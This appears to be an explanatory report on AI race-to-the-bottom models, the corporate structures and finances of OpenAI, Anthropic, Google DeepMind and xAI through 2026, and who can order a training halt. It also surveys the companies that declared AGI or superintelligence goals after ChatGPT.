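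The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes a single winner and only that winner can cause a disaster in it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a developer can do harm well before it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety.

The teams also choose their level of safety only once. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds, and a developer that follows safety procedures half the time runs half the risk of disaster. When the same companies meet repeatedly, they can build trust and retaliate against those that cheat, so Askell and colleagues expect one-move games to make cooperation look harder than it is. They add that very rapid AI progress could turn the race back into something like a single move. In models from 2026, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe*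 and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, developers choose how fast to develop AI.

In the original model, precautions only slow a team down. In practice, customers may pay more for a safe product, and a company that releases a dangerous one may lose its reputation. The 2020 model with a shared market includes a chance that the public learns a developer was careless and refuses its product, so the developer gets nothing.

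The model also has no regulator. Drug companies want to reach the market quickly too, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people harmed by an AI system would not be its customers, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for. A company could also move to a country with looser rules. The original model describes an industry without these pressures, so it fits AI in 2019 better than it fits pharmaceuticals.

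### When rivals can cooperate

For Askell and colleagues, cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. They identify five things that make a company more likely to do this:

- It is confident that its rival will cooperate.
- It gains a lot if both cooperate.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the rival does not.
- It gains little by cutting corners while the rival is careful.
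- It loses a lot if both cut corners.

Suppose a company gets a payoff of 3 if both it and its rival are careful, 1 if neither is, 4 if it alone cuts corners and 0 if it alone is careful. It then does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. If fines and lawsuits reduce the payoff for being the only one to cut corners from 4 to 2, the company does better by being careful when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If it thinks the chance is lower than that, it still does better by cutting corners, so this penalty might not be enough between companies that deeply distrust each other.

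Companies can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the American nuclear industry's scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, more successful than the American chemical industry's, Responsible Care. The nuclear scheme may have worked better because a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could monitor it and impose real penalties.

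### Cheaper safety and cheaper compute

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues built a model in which research that makes safety precautions cheaper can fail to make AI development safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a safety breakthrough makes a system of a given performance less dangerous, but also lets a company increase performance at the same risk. Companies under competitive pressure may do so until the whole safety benefit is gone. Economists call this risk compensation.

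The benefit remains if companies are already close to their maximum performance, since they cannot easily trade the added safety for more speed. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at their limit, while more careful companies still have room to speed up. Modeling Cooperation also describes a case in which a breakthrough raises the total risk, but considers it highly unlikely in practice.

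Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead study a fall in the price of compute. In their model, each company divides the compute it buys between performance and safety. The parameter α is how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. For identical companies, cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β.

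If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If a company then doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29% when θ = 2 but rise by about 19% when θ = 0.5. The model does not show which value is more realistic. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they grow, but there was much less research on how safety scales than on how performance does. How safety scales matters because the computing cost of running AI has been falling quickly.

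Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to one company can make a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This works only if the company values performance only as a means of winning. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to the somewhat more careful company, because the rival may take greater risks to keep up. They tested these claims by computer for many combinations of parameters but did not prove them mathematically.

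### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that merely describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, as an actual race could. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

The usual reply is that the incentives exist whatever anyone calls them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accept this, acknowledging that research groups were already competing for scarce talent and that China had announced ambitious national goals. In the 2013 model, teams cut corners because of the prize and the number of rivals, whether or not anyone mentions a race.

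But what people say can change how they see their rivals, which also affects the model's results. Talk of a contest that only one side can win could increase enmity, and exaggerating a rival's progress could make a comfortable lead look narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. To study the worst case, Askell and colleagues often assume that companies care only about profit, but they warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

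The objection is most persuasive when one side is not yet racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans believe that a race is under way. If the paper is right, American officials who act as though a race is under way may give China a reason to start racing.

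## How AGI companies are financed and controlled, 2019 to 2026

An AI company's investors, directors, founders and staff may disagree about whether to slow down, though formal race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker. The company's legal structure helps determine who prevails. OpenAI and Anthropic each designed an unusual structure because they needed investors' money but did not want investors to have the final say.

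AGI companies needed money mainly for compute. Donors had given OpenAI about $135 million in all, but it expected to need billions when it announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. Compute cost Anthropic almost $9 billion in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Unlike a charity, a company can sell shares to cover such costs, but the buyers expect a profit and usually a vote.

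### OpenAI's capped-profit company

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company that limited how much its investors could earn. The original non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's board had a duty to the mission in the Charter. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

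OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that person's share of the profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

The cap was meant to stop a few shareholders from keeping most of the wealth that AGI might create. It did much less to encourage caution. An investor who had received 40 times their investment was still far below the cap and gained from every extra dollar of profit, like a shareholder in any other company. Only the non-profit's control of the board could make the company give up profit for safety.

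### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. OpenAI agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft received a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached it. This clause was supposed to keep the most powerful technology under the non-profit's control, however much Microsoft had paid for the research. It also meant that OpenAI could gain financially by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had reason to dispute any declaration. The reported $100 billion earnings requirement protected Microsoft, but it had little to do with how intelligent or dangerous a system was.

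### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. The only reason they gave publicly was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, could not veto the decision. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

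Altman returned within five days, and of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate the dismissal later found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The episode is good evidence that a board can have full legal control and still be unable to enforce an unpopular decision. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work there, and the non-profit would have controlled very little. The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board ordered a halt for safety. The directors gave employees almost no explanation, and they were replacing a popular leader, not stopping a project that staff considered dangerous. Employees might have supported a board that showed them a specific danger.

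### The 2025 conversion

Investors increasingly wanted ordinary shares. The investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a plan under which the non-profit would give up control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

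OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation can receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

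The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns. Under the old structure, the non-profit stood to gain most if OpenAI became profitable enough for investors to reach that cap. It now owns about a quarter of the company, however well OpenAI does. The new arrangement is probably better for the non-profit if OpenAI is an ordinary commercial success, and worse if AGI produces the enormous profits that the cap was designed for.

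The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. As a condition of not opposing the conversion, Delaware's attorney general required the directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also order the company not to release a model. That power would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during testing.

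OpenAI and Microsoft changed the AGI clause at the same time, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

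The panel made it harder for OpenAI to use the definition of AGI to its own advantage, but a declaration of AGI now had fewer effects on the contract. Later changes to the agreement appear to have removed the remaining effects. If Brockman is right that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract, OpenAI can now call a model AGI without affecting what it owes Microsoft.

Musk sued to stop the conversion, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose he had donated to support. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to pause the conversion during the case, and OpenAI completed it that October. Despite the lawsuit, OpenAI also sought more investment and planned to list its shares.

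### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI still depends on investors because it spends far more than it earns. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, an operating loss of about $21 billion. The figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, but OpenAI has not filed the accounts with a regulator. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its largest shareholders.

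The figures for 2026 are much less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and might reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not the amount OpenAI had earned in 2026. Axios had reported in late September, also from unnamed sources, that annual recurring revenue was already near $70 billion. The two reports may have measured different things, but they differ by about $20 billion, so neither figure is a good basis for judging what a pause would cost.

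OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new investment, and hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic went public. OpenAI was expected to go public as early as 2027. A company that needs to raise money soon has more to lose from a pause than one that has just raised it, because investors can respond to the pause by offering a lower price or waiting.

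### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their company the next year as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors can accept lower profits for the sake of the mission, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law protects directors who choose caution but does not require them to. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for failing to balance profit and the mission, so people outside the company who might suffer from an accident cannot bring such a suit.

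Anthropic's founders therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic explains that it wanted directors who would balance profit and public benefit when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond it. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it could at first elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three. Kingston notes in a forum discussion that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

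The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive directly. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they can only elect and remove directors. To stop a training run against his wishes, they would have to persuade the directors to order a halt, or replace those who refused. That could work over weeks or months, but it would be a slow response to a sudden danger.

Shareholders could also overrule the Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by ailabwatch, reports that under the charter that applied before the listing, changing its provisions required at least 75% of the board and a large shareholder vote. According to the charter text it quotes, the shareholder vote passed if holders of 85% of the voting power approved, or if the founders and large majorities of certain earlier investors did. The Trust's own shares were excluded in both cases.

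### Control after the listing

Anthropic submitted a draft of its registration statement, known as an S-1, confidentially on 1 June 2026 and published a full version on 26 October. This document tells potential investors about a company's finances, control and risks. Anthropic's sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share, 49.9% of the total on general matters |
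| F | The seven founders, through a single company | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |

Class F consists of one share, which keeps 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. The founders can therefore win any general shareholder vote, including elections for directors the Trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of the seven can decide, even against Amodei. Public shareholders can vote, but they cannot win a general vote that the founders oppose. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) overstates this when it objects that they have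 "zero voice".

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust under the new arrangement. This makes the Trust weaker against Anthropic's own people than against outside investors. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, so a halt that lowered the share price would cost them a lot. But they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal financial interest in avoiding a halt. Employees' votes depend mainly on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Founders and employees could also oppose a halt for non-financial reasons, such as a belief that a less careful rival would take the lead.

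KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and Class F ends. An outside investor would then need more than one election to replace most of the board, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Shareholders who wanted a more cautious board would face the same delay.

### Amazon, Google and the public market

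Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before 2026. It then added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026). After Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, Amazon held 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (Asianet Newsable). At the listing price, the two stakes were worth about $159 billion and $147 billion. Neither company's shares carry a general vote, so neither can use them to dismiss a cautious board.

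Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers, without voting any shares. Anthropic has committed to spending $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by thezvi. The three companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers while offering competing models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk that these companies could favour their own products or limit its access to compute.

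Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock at $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar rights. Fortune (2026) put its value at $183 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's sale was widely reported as the largest stock-market listing ever, ahead of a sale of about $75 billion by Musk's SpaceX in June. The Los Angeles Times puts the SpaceX sale at $86 billion, which would make Anthropic's the second largest.

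Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, although Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Google was partly fulfilling an earlier commitment. Most of the seven supply chips or cloud services to AI companies, so some of Anthropic's spending on compute will return to its investors. If Anthropic trained fewer models, these shareholders could lose money on both their shares and their sales.

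The revenue figures in Anthropic's S-1 are firmer than any public figures for OpenAI in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, compared with $2.6 billion a year earlier. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because lenders could convert their loans into shares and this right became more valuable as the company did. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in those six months, according to thezvi.

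In the section on risks, Anthropic tells investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quotes the passage. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports a similar warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind. Companies list every plausible risk in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic expects caution to cause heavy losses. The warning also means that shareholders bought their stock knowing the company might put safety ahead of growth, which would make it harder for them to claim later that Anthropic had misled them.

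The S-1 also contains a reason for Anthropic not to stop for long. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and said that new models drive customers' usage. The founders have enough votes to ignore shareholders who complain about a delay, but customers may not wait for the next model.

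### Google DeepMind and xAI

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, so the lab does not have to find its own investors. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and can pay for research that earns nothing for years. Its chief executive and board control the budget. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes that together give them a majority, so they can decide who sits on the board. After Google ended talks in 2021 about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure, DeepMind's leaders had no comparable power.

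Alphabet's advertising profits may no longer be enough to fund its AI spending. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Even so, Alphabet could stop training new models without endangering the company's survival. If customers moved to Anthropic, Alphabet would recover part of the loss through its Anthropic shares and Anthropic's cloud contracts, but it would have no such compensation if they moved to OpenAI.

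xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of SpaceX and under Musk's control. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in his hands, while Anthropic's divided it among seven founders, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* points out. Musk can order a halt faster than anyone at the other three, and can also refuse one when everyone around him wants it. Sutskever and Brockman had objected to his gaining this kind of power at OpenAI.

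SpaceX also sells compute to Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If xAI stopped training, SpaceX might be able to rent out the idle chips as well. SpaceX would then lose less money from the halt, but the halt would also do less to slow AI development, because another laboratory would be using the chips.

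### Who can order a halt, and at what cost

| Developer | Who can order a halt | Who can replace them | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives and directors, and the Foundation's safety committee for releases | The OpenAI Foundation | Investors and customers |
| Anthropic | Executives and directors | The Trust for most directors, the founders for the others | Customers and investors |
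| Google DeepMind | Its own leaders and Alphabet's executives and directors | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | Alphabet's profits |
| xAI | Musk | In practice, nobody without his agreement | SpaceX's revenue and investors |

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, argues that nobody around Anthropic is set up to stop it from building its next model. The essay considers management's own safety policy, customers, compute suppliers, public shareholders and the Trust, and finds that none has a binding rule that would require a halt at a certain point. This is a fair criticism of the Trust, which chooses directors but does not decide when a model is too dangerous to train. The essay probably goes too far in dismissing management. Both Anthropic and OpenAI halted some training in 2026, so the people in charge can stop when they think it necessary. They have much less to force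 them to stop when they do not.

The cost of a pause depends on what the company halts. If Anthropic withdrew all its models for three months, it would lose about $20 billion in revenue at its October 2026 rate of $81 billion a year. If it only stopped training new models, it could keep selling its existing ones, and would lose little at first but more as rivals released better models. Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its computing costs are fixed, so its suppliers would still expect payment.

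Anthropic could probably afford a short halt to training. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and expected about $104.8 billion more from the two share sales in November. Of its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, $70.7 billion was due within a year of the end of September. The cash and the new money would cover that more than three times over, even without revenue. The comparison is rough because it leaves out salaries and other costs and assumes that Anthropic spent little of its cash after June. A halt of several years would be far harder to finance, since most of the commitments come due later and Anthropic would be relying on ageing models for revenue.

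The stock market has provided only weak evidence about how much a shorter delay costs. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on 30 November, when it described how it had postponed a training run. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the postponement. Investors had also known about the postponement for more than a month, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its S-1.

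## How the field of corporate programmes grew after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

At the end of 2022, only a handful of companies had said they meant to build AGI. By the end of 2026, the group included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance, along with start-ups in the United States, Britain and China. Much of this growth followed the success of ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and Google's alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. ChatGPT gave people a chat window for using a language model much like those OpenAI was already selling to programmers. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that 100 million were using it by January 2023.

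Google had comparable technology. Its researchers had published the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and its staff were testing a chatbot called LaMDA. But Google had more to lose from a chatbot that made things up. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because of the risk to its reputation. That month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products.

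Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. An advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

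Google behaved much like the leader in the 2013 race model, who takes fewer precautions when it finds a rival close behind. But the precautions Google gave up mostly protected its reputation, since a 2023 chatbot was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also changed course. It had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the race had begun.

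In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The two had worked largely apart, with separate code and separate requests for Google's computers. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining them would speed up progress, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. DeepMind's leaders, who had spent years asking for more independence, became responsible for the models in Google's main products. DeepMind had aimed to build human-level AI since 2010, and ChatGPT gave Google a reason to put far more of its resources behind that work.

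### xAI

Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a good version. Altman had used much the same argument in 2015 to persuade Musk to help start OpenAI.

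xAI's stated aim is to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk told an audience at the launch that this meant building an AGI whose purpose was curiosity about the world, so xAI passes the test of a declared goal.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2024 that the company would build "general intelligence" and release it openly where it could do so responsibly. He told The Verge that Meta needed general intelligence for its products, and that stating this goal was important because the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems. Such announcements can therefore be partly intended to recruit researchers, and can be a weak guide to how soon a company expects to succeed.

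Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in 2025, and Zuckerberg rebuilt the programme. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone". Later that year he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Meta released its next leading model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

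In November 2026 Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, and he urged the industry to leave its default path. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing AGI by itself until a new agreement lifted the restriction. Nine days later, in November 2025, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and serves people. He says he rejects talk of a race to AGI, though Microsoft was entering a field where its competitors were already spending heavily.

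Amazon can be counted only tentatively among the companies trying to build human-level AI. In 2023 it put Rohit Prasad, who had led work on its Alexa assistant, in charge of a group called Artificial General Intelligence, and in December 2024 it opened an "AGI lab" in San Francisco to build agents that use computers. The names suggest that goal, but Amazon's announcements mostly describe useful products, and its largest stake in frontier AI is its investment in Anthropic.

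### Newer start-ups

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it would sell nothing until it had built one, to avoid commercial pressure to rush. By April 2025, investors had put in about $3 billion and valued the company at $32 billion. This plan removes the pressure to release products, but the company still has to keep its investors and staff while rivals advance.

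Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company announced in 2025 that it was working on superintelligent autonomous systems, and it raised $2 billion that October. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that also aims to build superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. It raised $2 billion in its first round, but says it aims to build AI that people can understand and adapt to their own needs.

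### Chinese companies

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. In April 2023 High-Flyer said it would set up a research organisation to explore AGI, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since called AGI the company's destination. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 when it published R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning. The chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Reports that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million on training had alarmed investors. That figure covered the final training run of the model underlying R1, and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

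Alibaba has described its route in the most detail. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its main objective in AI, and in September he called AGI only the starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence. He set out three stages: AI first learns to reason from human knowledge, then acts in the world by using tools, and finally improves itself by learning directly from real-world data, until it surpasses people. The last stage is a form of recursive self-improvement. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

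ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a research team called Seed in 2023 to look for new approaches to general intelligence. It added a long-term AGI programme, Seed Edge, in January 2025. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, has said he wants to build models that achieve AGI.

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic's listing, with prospectuses that presented AGI as the purpose of their research. A company can face legal claims for misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence of a real programme than a remark at a conference, although a court could not easily check whether a company was "pursuing AGI". The two companies raised about $1.2 billion between them, and Anthropic and its shareholders later sold stock worth almost 70 times as much.

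### The programmes in December 2026

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that the three leading American developers all released new flagship models within ten days in November. In *AI #197*, from early December, the blogger Zvi still called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. The dates in the table mark an early, clear public statement of the goal, though some companies had hinted at it before.

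| Organisation | Its words for the goal | Declared | Owner | Main source of money | Recent leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Solving intelligence", later AGI | 2010 | Alphabet | Alphabet's profits | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| OpenAI | "Safe and beneficial AGI" | 2018 | Investors, staff and its Foundation | Investors and customers | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | 2024 | Listed company | Customers and investors | Claude Fable 5.2 |
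| xAI | AGI to "understand the true nature of the universe" | 2023 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Grok 4 series |
| Meta | "General intelligence", later "personal superintelligence" | 2024 | Listed company under Zuckerberg's control | Advertising | Muse series |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | 2025 | Listed company | Software and cloud services | MAI series |
| Amazon (uncertain) | "AGI", in the name of a group | 2023 | Listed company | Retail and cloud services | Nova series |
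| Safe Superintelligence | "A safe superintelligence" | 2024 | Founders and investors | Investors | None known |
| DeepSeek | AGI | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng and partners | High-Flyer, at least at first | V4 series |
| Alibaba | AGI, then "artificial superintelligence" | 2025 | Listed company | Retail and cloud services | Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance | "General intelligence" | 2025 | Founders, staff and investors | Advertising | Seed 2 series |
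| Moonshot AI | AGI | 2023 | Founders and investors, including Alibaba | Investors | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu | AGI | 2025 | Listed company | Investors and business customers | GLM-5 series |
| MiniMax | AGI | 2025 | Listed company | Investors and app users | M series |

Not every company in the table is a frontier laboratory. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American "frontier champions", compared with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns near the top. Microsoft, Amazon and Safe Superintelligence have the money for a serious attempt but have not shown a model at the level of the three American champions.

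Other companies train advanced models without declaring human-level AI as their goal. Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu released cheaper models in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The 2020 survey counted Baidu's research group as an AGI project, but Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told the New York Times that he did not believe in AGI.

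### Capital spending and data centres

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. The commentator Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the total on 30 October from each company's latest forecast:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
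| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Not all of this money goes towards AGI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and three of the four companies rent much of their computing to customers. But the total leaves out SpaceX, which planned to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments would count some spending twice, because those companies rent many of the buildings the others are putting up.

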